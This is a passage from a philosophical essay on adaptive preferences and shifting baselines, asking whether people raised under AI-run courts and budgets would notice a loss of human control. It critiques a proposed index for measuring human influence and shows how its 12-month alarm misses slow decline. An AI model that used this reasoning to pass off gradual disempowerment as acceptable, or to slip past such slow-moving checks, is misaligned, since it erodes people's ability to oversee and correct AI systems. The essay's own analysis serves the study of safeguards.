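Alison Jaggar, a philosopher who has written on Nussbaum's methods, objects that the appeal to adaptation lets a philosopher accept the answers that agree with her list and explain away the rest. A poor woman's wish for schooling would be treated as her own view, but her lack of interest in it as a deformed preference. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), which deals with disability, notes a related worry, that dismissing people's strongly held preferences as unreliable calls their rationality into question.

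This objection is especially strong here because the critics of a handover have adapted too. Everyone now alive grew up under human-run institutions, mostly without a serious alternative. If lifelong familiarity discredits the later generation's liking for AI courts, it should also discredit our liking for human ones. A critic who wants to treat the two generations differently has to argue about the courts themselves.

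Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two ways a state could disrespect people. It would deny them what she calls primary recognition respect if it forced them to live by Nussbaum's list of capabilities instead of their own convictions. Nussbaum avoids this because she asks governments to provide opportunities that people are free to decline. A government that ensures a person can be well nourished, for example, need not stop her from fasting. But a state that leaves people alone could still deny them secondary recognition respect if, by adopting an official list, it refused to recognise as valuable any preference that conflicts with it. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences secures only the primary kind. She argues that Nussbaum's account still depends on the view that there is one objective human good at which everyone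 should aim, although Nussbaum later moved away from that view.

Nussbaum's defenders can reply that a government has to provide something, and that a government that closes the last human court is also judging what people should want. Closing it also seems the worse mistake, since people who want a human judge would lose the option entirely, while keeping a few human judges would take only some tax money from those happy with AI ones. That is a good reason to preserve choice where individuals can choose separately. It helps less with a city budget, because a city can have only one, and if most citizens prefer the AI system's version, the rest must live with it. Capabilities of this sort also need upkeep, because if nobody uses the human courts for thirty years, there may be no one left who knows how to run them.

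I think Sen would reply to the charge of disrespect that underfed people are underfed whatever they say about it, and that pointing this out insults nobody. This reply works well for food but less well for political control, where the disagreement is about values and the people being corrected may have thought about those values.

### Shrewd bargains

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to keep the idea of adaptive preference without portraying deprived people as dupes. She denies that adaptation spreads through a person's whole character. A woman may eat last and least because she thinks that is proper, and still fight skilfully for her daughter's schooling. Or she may dislike a custom but comply because marriage, income and protection depend on it, so that what looks like acceptance can be the best option available. Vasanti, for example, eventually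 left her husband and got a loan from a women's organisation to support herself.

Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that don't support such flourishing, and if we believe the person might change it after examining it and living in better conditions. A development worker who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive should treat this as a reason to start a conversation with her, and should be ready to find that she understands her situation better than the worker does.

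For a later generation, this means that competence in daily life does not prove that people have not adapted. They may haggle over contracts, sue their landlords and switch schools when the teaching is poor, yet never ask who decides what the schools are for. Accepting AI-run institutions does not prove that people have adapted, either, because some will have noticed the loss of control and judged that quick, free justice is worth it. That may be sensible when the alternative is a human court with a two-year queue, but the choice shows how they compare those two courts, not how much they would value control if they had to give up less for it.

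Khader's definition relies on a conception of flourishing, and Terlazzo thinks it runs into the same trouble as Nussbaum's. Khader's defence is that her conception is vague and minimal, and that people work out the details by discussing them across cultures. Most people would probably agree that someone who is hungry or beaten is not flourishing. It is much less certain that they would say the same of someone living under a well-run government they cannot change, and Khader's first condition depends on whether they would.

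### A red herring?

Dale Dorsey argued in a 2017 paper that adaptive preferences are a red herring. If two women have the same life and the same wants, it is hard to see why one should be worse off because she came to want that life for lack of other options, while the other would have wanted it anyway. If Jayamma's situation was bad, the load and the pay made it so, and it would have been just as bad if she had raged against it every day. On this view, what matters is whether the life is good, and talk of adaptation does not help answer that.

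I think Dorsey is right about what makes lives good or bad, but that his point doesn't undermine Sen's use of adaptation. Sen needs adaptation to explain why people saying they are satisfied is weak evidence of their well-being. A doctor needs to know whether a patient has taken painkillers for a similar reason. Painkillers don't injure the leg, but they are a reason to X-ray it even though the patient says it doesn't hurt.

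Dorsey's argument shows that later generations could adapt to a handover without having lost anything, though critics sometimes write as if adaptation were proof of loss. If a good life consists entirely in feeling happy, the contented generation has good lives, however it came to be contented. People who reject that conclusion disagree with hedonism and have to argue against it directly.

### What an outside judge would have to show

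A doctor who doubted that the Singur widows were well could have weighed them. Human control can't be measured as directly, but much of it is observable. An outside evaluator could find out how often people have got an AI court's ruling overturned, whether the elected council has ever made a lasting change to the budget against the system's advice, and what would happen to a town that voted to hire human judges. If nothing people do makes a difference, they lack the capability for control, however satisfied they say they are in surveys.

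The judge would then have to say why the lack is bad for people. She might find present harms that people have stopped noticing, as life expectancy figures showed in Bihar. She might show that nobody could correct a serious failure if one occurred. Or she might argue that taking part in governing oneself belongs to a good life even when everything goes well. This last claim is the hardest to establish, and she would have to put it to the people concerned. If they heard her out, tried some real control for a few years and handed it back, she should start to doubt her view.

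She would also need to compare what the later generation has with what actual human governments have provided, rather than with what an ideal one would provide, since no human government has been ideal. People made the decisions at every level of the government that failed Bengal in 1943, but the villagers of Singur had very little control over any of those decisions.

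## Fishers of the Gulf of California: how each generation takes its own start as normal

To compare a later generation with its ancestors, someone has to know how the ancestors lived. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that his profession lacked this kind of knowledge about fish. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, he wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists measures change against the stock sizes and species mix at the start of its careers. By the time the next generation starts work there are fewer fish, and the smaller number becomes the new baseline.

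In an invented example, a fish stock stands at 100 in 1900, 80 in 1930, 60 in 1960 and 40 in 1990. A scientist who works from 1930 to 1960 sees a loss of a quarter. Her successor, who works from 1960 to 1990, sees a loss of a third. Both are right about the decline during their own careers, but neither notices that the stock has shrunk by 60% since 1900. Pauly thought scientists who worked this way would underestimate the losses from overfishing and set their recovery targets too low.

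His remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data, much as astronomers use ancient records of comets and supernovae. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the Kattegat in the 1920s and was annoyed when bluefin tuna tangled in his nets, because nobody would buy the tuna.

### Three generations on one coast

Ten years later Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea on fishers along Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had once been abundant or productive and no longer were. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones, and four times as many depleted sites. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

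The older fishers could name more lost species simply because they had been watching for longer, since the researchers found no sign that losses had slowed for the younger generations. But few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, or that sites close to shore had ever been productive, and this does support Pauly. The people who could have told them were still alive. Perhaps they did tell them, and the young didn't believe it because old fishermen have a reputation for exaggerating.

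A later study of this kind, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, found that the least experienced line fishers at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil named 2.0 overexploited species on average, the middle group 5.5 and the most experienced 10.5. Another, *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea* (Veneroni and Fernandes, 2021), found corresponding averages of 2.5, 3.7 and 5.4 in Italy. Experience accounted for only about 17% of the variation among the Italian fishers, so years of fishing were a poor guide to any one person's answer. The difference between groups was starker for seabed animals such as starfish and sponges. Every veteran named at least one that had declined, whereas 46% of novices thought none had.

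In Arraial do Cabo, 73% of the older fishers who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) regarded a certain shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Someone who believes the shark is naturally rare would see nothing to restore, and so would have no reason to support a ban on catching it. Beginners also had less reason to suspect a loss because species that earlier fishers ignored or used as bait had become the main catch, and a boat full of them now counted as a good day.

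### How good is the evidence?

Old and young people can disagree about the past even when no baseline has shifted, because old people may remember a golden age that never happened, which researchers call memory illusion. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed two conditions for identifying a shifted baseline. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If these conditions hold and younger or less experienced people perceive less change than older ones, the cause may be generational amnesia, in which knowledge is lost because older people don't pass on their experience. If people who lived through the change believe that things were always as they are now, the cause may be personal amnesia, in which they have forgotten their own experience.

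Personal amnesia would leave less time to correct a mistake about a handover to AI. People who had used human courts might live another fifty years, but their accounts would be unreliable if they gradually came to remember those courts as being much like the AI-run ones.

In the first systematic review of the subject, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), Soga and Gaston collected 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of what people perceived. Older people had the higher baseline on 55 measures and younger people on 9, while 13 were unclear or conflicting. If age made no difference, the 64 clear results should have split about evenly. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fish, where older people had the higher baseline in 22 of 23 clear results, compared with 24 of 31 for climate change.

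This is good evidence that older and younger people tend to differ, but weaker evidence that Pauly's mechanism explains the difference. Most of the studies gave no detailed record of past conditions at their sites, so nobody can check whether they meet Papworth's second condition, although Soga and Gaston point out that nearly all the places were deteriorating. Fisheries researchers who looked for an age gap and found none may not have published. Evening the count would take 46 unpublished results in the opposite direction, which seems too many to be plausible, but a smaller number could have made the effect look more consistent than it is. The method also counts tiny and huge differences equally.

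A more serious gap is that none of the studies followed a population over time. Perhaps fishers always know little about the past at twenty-five and have learned about it from older crewmates by fifty. Any single survey would then find a difference between age groups, even though the community was losing no knowledge.

Few studies also cover the experts Pauly had in mind, since about 80% of the measures in the review come from people such as fishers and farmers. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England, asking about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species. Experience made no significant difference to any of these answers, and the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might find would be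 too small to matter much in practice.

Yet Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, did find the effect when they asked the British public about ten bird species. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that knowledge and personal experience of nature helped people overcome the age gap. The results probably differ because Britain has decades of bird counts and the people who manage birds work with them. If so, baselines shift mainly where people have to rely on their own memories, and keeping counts that people read does much to prevent the shift.

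### Not knowing and not minding

A fisher who thinks that sharks were always rare is mistaken, and he can learn otherwise from old catch records. Another fisher may have read the records and still not care whether the sharks come back. He isn't mistaken about any fact, so more records won't change his mind. Both men would give the same answer if an interviewer asked whether they were satisfied with the sea.

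Children can care about pollution without knowing that their own city is polluted. In *Environmental Amnesia*, the psychologist Peter Kahn (2015) recalls a 1995 study in which he and a co-author interviewed 72 Black children in inner-city Houston. The children took pollution seriously. One said that polluting the air was wrong because people get sick, which bothered the child because "that could be another person’s life". About two-thirds knew about air and water pollution in general, but only about a third thought Houston had such problems, although it was among the more polluted cities in the United States.

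In *Children's Affiliations with Nature* (2002), Kahn drew on five interview studies with children to describe what he called environmental generational amnesia. His most recent account, *Environmental Generational Amnesia* (2026), puts the baseline in childhood, whereas Pauly put it at the start of a career. The Houston study fits this account, but it is not direct evidence that a baseline falls over time, because it had no earlier generation to compare the children with. It shows that people can understand a harm, condemn it, and fail to recognize it where they live. Children in an AI-run city might similarly learn about dictatorships at school and be horrified, without any of them thinking to ask whether their parents' votes change anything.

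Clear cases of indifference are harder to find. *Environmental Distress Among Dutch Young Adults* describes "emotional indifference" towards natural surroundings in a substantial part of its sample and suggests shifted baselines as one explanation. The researchers did not test this, and people can know how many birds a meadow used to have and still be indifferent to it.

In Florida, a strong lobby of recreational and commercial fishers wants to cull the goliath grouper, a huge fish that was once commercially extinct there and has begun to return. The fishers may seem not to mind the loss of the species, or worse, partly because they overestimate its recovery. *Should the Critically Endangered Goliath grouper Epinephelus itajara be culled in Florida* (2012) explains that they take each grouper they meet at a formerly empty site as a sign of recovery, so they think the species has recovered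 more than scientific surveys show. They also blame it for their declining catches of other fish. Better information might therefore remove some of their hostility, but it would not persuade a fisher who simply prefers a sea with more lobster and fewer grouper.

One way to distinguish ignorance from indifference is to give people the facts and see whether they still don't care. Ignorance probably explains some apparent indifference, since McClenachan and colleagues reported in 2018 that shifted baselines reduce people's willingness to pay for conservation. But Soga and Gaston warn that giving people information often has a limited and short-lived effect. They also excluded studies that measured only support for environmental action, to avoid confusing what people know with what they care about. The 73 studies they included therefore provide evidence about what people don't know, but little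 about whether they would care if they knew.

The woman who took her landlord to an AI court knows that human judges existed, just as young fishers in the Gulf know what a grouper is. She may not know how much influence ordinary people used to have, such as how often residents got a draft budget thrown out or a strike changed a law. There are far more records of past governments than of past fish stocks, so this ignorance should be fairly easy to correct. She would also learn about bribes and two-year queues from the same records.

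Forgetting the past doesn't always make people happier with the present. Baselines can rise when conditions improve, and Jones, Turvey and Papworth found signs of this for one of the six bird species they studied. Someone who has never waited two years for a hearing may resent waiting an afternoon. Generational amnesia therefore gives us reason to expect later generations to judge their courts without a proper comparison, but not to expect them to like those courts.

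If people know the facts and still don't mind, one can let them try what they have lacked, as some experiments have done. Until they try it, it is unclear whether they have judged human control unimportant or have never had enough of it to form a view.

### Counting human influence

The problem of shifting baselines that Pauly described can be solved because people can count fish. The nearest equivalents for human control are counts of how many court rulings people overturn and how many budgets they amend. To detect a slow loss of control, someone would have to start counting early and use the same method for decades.

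One worked proposal, Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026), covers culture but not courts or budgets. It starts from the argument that cultural loss is "self-concealing". Sahoo says people notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but culture forms the preferences by which they judge their situation. If AI systems gradually change what people find meaningful or worth defending, people will experience a change in what they want without feeling that they have lost anything. Public consultations, boycotts and elections all depend on somebody objecting, so they can't reliably stop this change. Sahoo concludes that governments have to set up safeguards beforehand.

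The contrast with politics seems too sharp. People who remember when their votes had consequences may notice that their votes no longer matter, but people born later have no such memory. Sahoo's earlier paper on policy myopia described people losing political control just as imperceptibly. The argument about culture also proves less than it seems to, because ordinary cultural change alters people's wants without feeling like a loss, and few people today miss duelling, for example. Sahoo, like Kulveit and colleagues, needs an account of welfare to call a change a loss, but *Memetic Capture* refers to "human flourishing" without defining it.

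Still, the argument is a good reason to measure something other than satisfaction. Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four sub-indices. The table shows each on a scale from 0 to 100, with invented values.

| Sub-index | What it measures | Invented case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans | AI-made works take 55% of attention | 45 |
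| Selection | Share of decisions about what to promote or distribute that are under meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience | Humans oversee 60% | 60 |
| Participation | Time spent with other people as a share of all social time, including time with AI | 15 hours a week with people, 5 with AI | 75 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture relative to human-made culture, capped at 100 | AI-made culture has 90% of the variety | 90 |

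For variety, Sahoo uses Shannon entropy, a quantity that is zero when every work belongs to one category and highest when works are spread evenly over many. The categories would cover languages, artistic traditions and values. The overall index is a weighted sum,

C = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity,

where the four weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the invented society scores (45 + 60 + 75 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. Sahoo would leave the weights to standing assemblies of citizens, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, because experts who fixed them would be imposing their own values.

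In a weighted sum, a high score on one sub-index can offset a low score on another. If AI systems made every work, chose what everyone saw and replaced all human company, but did so with great variety, the society would still score 25. Sahoo partly deals with this by applying the alarm described below to each sub-index separately.

The index has a deeper limitation, which is that it compares humans with AI without considering which humans are in charge. A country in which state censors chose every book and broadcast could score close to 100 on selection because the censors are human, even if most people there had almost no control over their institutions. A high score would at most show that AI had not displaced people, and a fall from 90 to 40 would be a reason to investigate.

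### Ten years without a review

Sahoo's alarm goes off when any sub-index falls within 12 months by more percentage points than the limit set by the citizens' assemblies. Regulators must then carry out a review, in which the companies deploying the AI systems bear the burden of proof.

Assume that they choose 5 points, and that the participation sub-index starts at 80 and drops by 4 points every year.

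| Year | Participation | Fall over the past 12 months | Fall since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | – |
| 1 | 76 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 72 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 40 |

After ten years the sub-index has halved without triggering a review. For someone with 20 hours of social time a week, this would mean going from 16 hours with other people to 8. If the sub-index kept falling by the same amount each year, it would reach zero after twenty years without ever triggering a review.

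This conflicts with a formal result in *Memetic Capture* that cultural damage cannot spread undetected to the economy and politics for longer than the alarm's 12-month period. The proof sketch assumes that such damage will lower a sub-index by more than the threshold within that period, but slow damage does not, and gradual disempowerment is slow by definition.

A lower threshold would still miss slower declines. With a limit of 3 points, a yearly fall of 4 would trigger a review but a yearly fall of 3 would not. A very low threshold would also trigger reviews when nothing had changed, because the participation figures would come partly from population surveys, whose results vary somewhat by chance from year to year.

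Anyone could see the decline by plotting the totals, since Sahoo also requires companies to report their effect on the sub-indices every quarter. But somebody would have to think to look back ten years, and persuade people who had grown used to 44 that 40 was alarming. The 12-month rule has the fault that Pauly found in fisheries scientists, except that its baseline moves every year instead of once per career.

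### Choosing a year and keeping it

The obvious fix is to compare each sub-index with its level in a fixed year. If regulators had to act whenever participation was more than 5 points below its year 0 level, they would hold a review in year 2, when it was 72. Even a decline of one point a year would trigger a review in year 6. The 12-month rule is still worth keeping, because a sudden fall is easier to trace to a particular product.

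*Memetic Capture* already contains parts of this repair. It sets a minimum level for diversity and mentions "warning thresholds" for the sub-indices, which would catch a slow decline if they were fixed levels. But the assemblies that set these levels have rotating membership. After thirty years, most members might have grown up with participation at 50 and might lower the threshold to 45 in good faith.

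The diversity sub-index also has a baseline that can shift, because it divides the entropy of AI-made culture by that of human-made culture. Suppose these start at 2 and 4, for a score of 50. If human culture then becomes half as varied and officials update the figure, the score rises to 100, even though AI-made culture is no more varied than before. Sahoo acknowledges that the human baseline may shrink, and wants the assemblies to recalibrate the minimum when it does. Keeping the original human figure would be simpler and would not depend on anyone noticing the decline.

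One can object that any fixed baseline year is arbitrary, and the Gulf of California shows how hard it is to find a natural starting point. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006), in *Past marine fauna of the Gulf of California*, used early travellers' reports to trace the collapse of a pearl-oyster fishery that had lasted for two thousand years. The oyster beds were gone by 1940, so even the oldest fishers had started out on a depleted sea. If we go back to the first travellers, we still have to explain why we stop there. Choosing a baseline for human control is harder, because no past year had an ideal amount of it. In 1900, for example, humans ran every court and treasury, but most adults had no vote.

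The objection is weaker against an alarm than it first appears, because an alarm misses slow decline when its baseline keeps moving, and any fixed year avoids that. Economists measure inflation from an arbitrary base year, which does no harm as long as they don't keep changing it. Suppose the regulators in the example started five years late and took 60 as their reference level. They would still get a review in year 7, when participation was 52. They would miss the first 20 points of decline, which only older records could reveal, but they would catch the rest.

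The objection is much stronger when people use the baseline as a target. The Solutions Journal notes that laws sometimes require officials to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, 20 years earlier, when it was already depleted. Lawmakers needed a reason other than the date to want that many fish. Likewise, the amount of influence people had over their culture in 2026 was not necessarily the right amount.

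A fixed record can therefore show people changes they didn't know about, but it doesn't settle whether they should mind. Sahoo accepts that a community might look at the figures and choose, through fair procedures, to give AI an even larger part in its culture. Sahoo thinks the framework would have to respect that decision while keeping the means of changing course later, but sees no clean way to reconcile the two. Keeping those means would also be difficult in practice, because taxpayers who saw no need for the surveys, the archives or the training of people who could take over would have to go on paying for them.

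## Students in Beijing and East Germans: do people miss what they grew up without?

In December 2015 two economists, Chen and Yang, began giving university students in Beijing a free way around China's internet censorship. They wanted to know whether people who had grown up with censored news would read anything else if they could (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). The system that blocks foreign websites had been running since 2003, when most of the students were in primary school.

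The economists recruited about 1,800 students, mostly from one elite university, and set aside 331 who already paid for a tool to get past the censors. They divided the rest at random. One group of 313 got the tool free for 18 months. It normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. Another 650 got the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. This group received two months of newsletters describing blocked news sites and how their reporting differed from the domestic press, then two months of quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The remaining students got no tool, but the economists sent some of them the same newsletters and quizzes to check whether the material changed opinions by itself.

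Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got just the tool activated it, while 86% of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated the account within a week. The students who used the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news, and they showed no sign of reading more of it as the months passed.

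The newsletters didn't help either, but the quizzes raised reading of the *New York Times* to 5.6 minutes a week among encouraged students who had activated the tool. Many kept reading after the payments stopped, and they read far more in weeks with big stories that the domestic press left out, such as the Panama Papers. After the 18 months, Chen and Yang offered everyone the tool at $4.50 a month. About 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep it, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had never had it. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, puts continued interest in paying at 52%, but that includes students who only said they meant to buy some other tool.

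People can show little interest in something they have never had, yet want it for a long time once they have tried it. An official who looked only at students who had never tried uncensored news would have concluded that Beijing's students were content with censored news.

### Why they had not wanted it

Fear does not seem to be the main reason, since a payment of $2.50 is too small to overcome much of it. Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding their opinions, by asking half of them how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which. The totals from lists that included complete trust in the central government implied that 69.7% of students lacked it, and 68.9% of those asked directly said they lacked it. If students had been hiding their opinions, which Kuran calls preference falsification, the gap would have been larger.

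The students knew about the censorship (fewer than 1% said they were unaware of it), but they had underestimated how much they would learn from the blocked sites. They fall somewhere between the fisher who thinks sharks were always rare and the one who has read the records and doesn't care, because they knew something was missing but had little idea how valuable it was. A later generation could easily be in the same position about human control. School lessons can explain that people once drew up budgets, but they may not convey what it was like to have a say in one.

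In a feature by the American Economic Association, Yang said, "We need to tell people where to look." His results suggest that this isn't enough, because students didn't look even when newsletters showed them exactly where to.

The lasting demand may instead reflect a habit started by the quizzes, in which case the students resemble Elster's farm labourer, who has only got used to the city. Chen and Yang cannot rule this out, although the students also came to rate foreign outlets as more informative, which habit alone would not necessarily produce. More information also does not guarantee better judgement. The encouraged students guessed on average that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at about 3,046, some 317 points lower than the others. It ended at 3,307, so the students who had not been reading foreign news were closer. The result for one index in one year is mostly luck, but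 it is a reason not to assume that every change of mind makes a person's beliefs more accurate.

About three quarters of the encouraged students did not pay to keep the tool. Some probably found it too expensive or planned to buy a cheaper one. Others had presumably seen what it offered and could do without it, and their indifference deserves more weight than that of students who had never looked.

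People behave differently when they suddenly lose something they already use. Chen and Yang cite work by Hobbs and Roberts on China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014. Circumvention tools had been cheap for years, but the block led many users to get them and then visit other blocked sites for the first time. Gradual disempowerment may never prompt a similar reaction, because replacing any one official with an AI system takes away little that people were using.

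### East Germany after 1990

Germany is a better source of evidence than Beijing on how long the effects of an upbringing last. East Germans lived for 45 years under a state that kept incomes fairly equal and provided most social services. In October 1990, within a year of the fall of the Berlin Wall, they came under the West German system.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used a household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill or old, need care, or have families. East Germans had lived under a much more extensive state, yet in 1997 they were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that the state should bear most or all of the responsibility. Self-interest explained only about a quarter of this difference, even though eastern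 regions received large transfers.

The difference was greatest among those who had lived longest under Communism. East Germans born after 1975 were 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans of their age to favour the state. For those born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points. Age alone can't explain this, because in the West older people favoured the state less than young people did.

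By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that if it kept closing at that rate, the two populations would agree about 20 to 40 years after reunification. They attributed about two thirds of the change to people changing their minds and the rest to older people dying and younger ones replacing them.

Answers from 2017 suggest this was too quick. On support for the sick, the gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in fifteen years, to 9.8. At that pace it would take another 98 years to close. For unemployment, the same calculation has the gap closing by about 2025. A straight line through two surveys is a poor guide to the distant future, but the slowdown is informative. After 2002 individuals had mostly stopped changing their minds, and the remaining convergence came from younger generations replacing older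 ones.

Generational replacement may not fully remove the difference either. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East leaned more towards the state on all five questions, although the difference was statistically clear on only two. They had never lived under Communism, so they presumably picked up some of this leaning at home.

If 45 years of state provision could lead people to want it, decades of AI courts could probably lead people to want those too. The German figures also suggest that the change would be slow, and that people who missed human judges might pass the feeling on to children who had never seen one. But East Germans could keep talking about the welfare state because every German election was partly about it. A wish for human-run treasuries might fade sooner if no party took it up. Wanting the state to pay pensions is also different from wanting to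 have no say in who runs the state. East Germans protested in large numbers against having no say in 1989, and the survey didn't ask about it.

### Years lived under democracy

*(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. It uses surveys from more than 110 countries to test whether people who have lived longer under democracy support it more.

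Older people have usually lived under democracy for longer, but they also differ from the young in other ways. People may change as they age (an age effect), events such as a financial crisis may change everybody's views at once (a period effect), or people born at a certain time may differ from others all their lives (a cohort effect). A survey in one country can't fully separate these effects, because a person's age is the year of the interview minus the year of birth.

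Comparing countries helps because they became democratic at different times. Suppose researchers interview people in 2010 in Country A, which has been a democracy for a century, and Country B, which has been one since 1990. The table shows invented scores for support for democracy, along with years lived under democracy since the age of six, the age at which Acemoglu and colleagues start counting.

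| | Aged 60 | Aged 30 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: years of democracy | 54 | 24 | 30 |
| Country A: support | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Country B: years of democracy | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Country B: support | 55 | 53 | 2 |

In Country B, old and young have had equal experience of democracy, so the 2-point difference must come from something else, such as age or date of birth. If the same thing adds 2 points in Country A, the other 6 are associated with thirty extra years of democracy, or 2 points a decade. The method assumes that the age groups would otherwise have differed in the same way in both countries. To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether democracy before people were born affected their views. It shouldn't if the method works, and they found no significant effect.

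They estimate that ten more years of democracy raise support for it by only about 4% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If this effect adds up steadily, sixty years would make a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so people who had never lived in a democracy would support it only somewhat less than people who had always lived in one. The survey also covered an idea close to AI rule, having experts rather than the government decide what is best for the country. People with more years of democracy were less keen on it.

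Almost all of the effect comes from democracies that perform well, with economic growth, little corruption, peace or adequate public spending. Years in a failing democracy do not significantly raise support. Acemoglu and colleagues also did not find that autocracies gain support by performing well. This is some reason to doubt that later generations would come to approve of having no say in government just because it governed well.

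But the woman who took her landlord to an AI court votes in elections, and her city is well run. If an interviewer asked her about democracy, she might well credit it with the clean streets and the court's quick judgment. Her support for democracy could then rise, which the survey would count as a success, even as her control over the government fell.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of democracy before a person's birth, which seems to conflict with the finding that German children took after their eastern parents. The German researchers could link people to their own parents, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues had only each country's history, which may be too coarse to show what families pass on. Or parents may pass on their views about pensions more than their views about democracy. If so, a generation born after a handover would form its opinion of accountable government largely from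 its own experience.

### What people pay to keep a decision

People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, 2014) measured what people would give up to decide for themselves.

In their experiment, a player could make a decision or delegate it to another player. Whoever decided chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost the decider money but made success more likely. The first player stated the minimum effort the other player would have to make for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating, each of which amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later she put a price on the same two gambles with no decision attached.

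On average, players valued the gamble they got by delegating about 17% more than the one they got by deciding. A player who cared only about money would have valued the two equally. Someone who priced the gamble she got by deciding at $100 would have given up the decision only for a gamble worth about $117, so making the decision was itself worth about $17 to her.

When researchers repeated the experiment in France and Japan, neither a wish for power nor a wish for independence from other people explained this premium. In experiments with teams, those that agreed easily valued deciding much less than individuals did, often hardly at all, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. A city budget is a large team decision. If the result carries over, which is very uncertain, a harmonious city might hand its budget to an AI system without much regret, while one with bitter factions would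 resist.

People also seem to be satisfied with only a little control over a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. So the wish to decide could persist for generations and still do little to protect human control, if people were satisfied with approving a budget that AI systems had drawn up.

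All these participants had grown up making choices. The premium may be part of human nature, or it may exist because people value what they have always had, and experiments of this kind can't show which.

### Whether autonomy matters to people who do not value it

According to self-determination theory, everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships to do well, whether or not they want them, much as everyone needs vitamins. Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020) describe these needs as "critical resources". The rival view is that people benefit only from what their culture has taught them to want.

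The two views make different predictions, which Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested. Let W be a person's well-being, S how far her need for autonomy is satisfied, and V how much she values autonomy. Then

W = a + bS + cV + d(S × V).

If autonomy benefits only people who value it, d should be positive, because S makes more difference when V is high, but if it benefits everyone alike, d should be about zero. In a first study of 685 adolescents in Belgium and China, those with more autonomy had higher well-being, and the strength of this link did not depend on how important they said autonomy was. In a second study, 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States were asked how much they wanted their need for autonomy met, and their answers made no significant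 difference to the link either.

The psychologists call a person autonomous if she acts willingly and without feeling pressured, which she can do while depending on others. Chen and colleagues cite research in which acting willingly was more closely tied to well-being than making one's own decisions was. By this definition, someone who gladly leaves her disputes to an AI court has her need for autonomy met. The findings would count against AI-run institutions that made a later generation feel pushed around, even if that generation never thought about autonomy, but they give little support to the idea that people need human control to flourish.

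The studies also rely on people's own reports of their well-being. If the Singur widows could misjudge their health, people could misjudge whether they lack autonomy and how well their lives are going, and a correlation between the two answers would not reveal either mistake.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that if all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, that one is better. If a pig or a fool disagrees, it is because they "only know their own side of the question". Institutions are valuable for more than the pleasure they give, but it seems reasonable to apply Mill's rule to them with some care. It would exclude the judgments of the later generation, which knows only AI rule, and also those of everyone alive today, because they have never lived under it.

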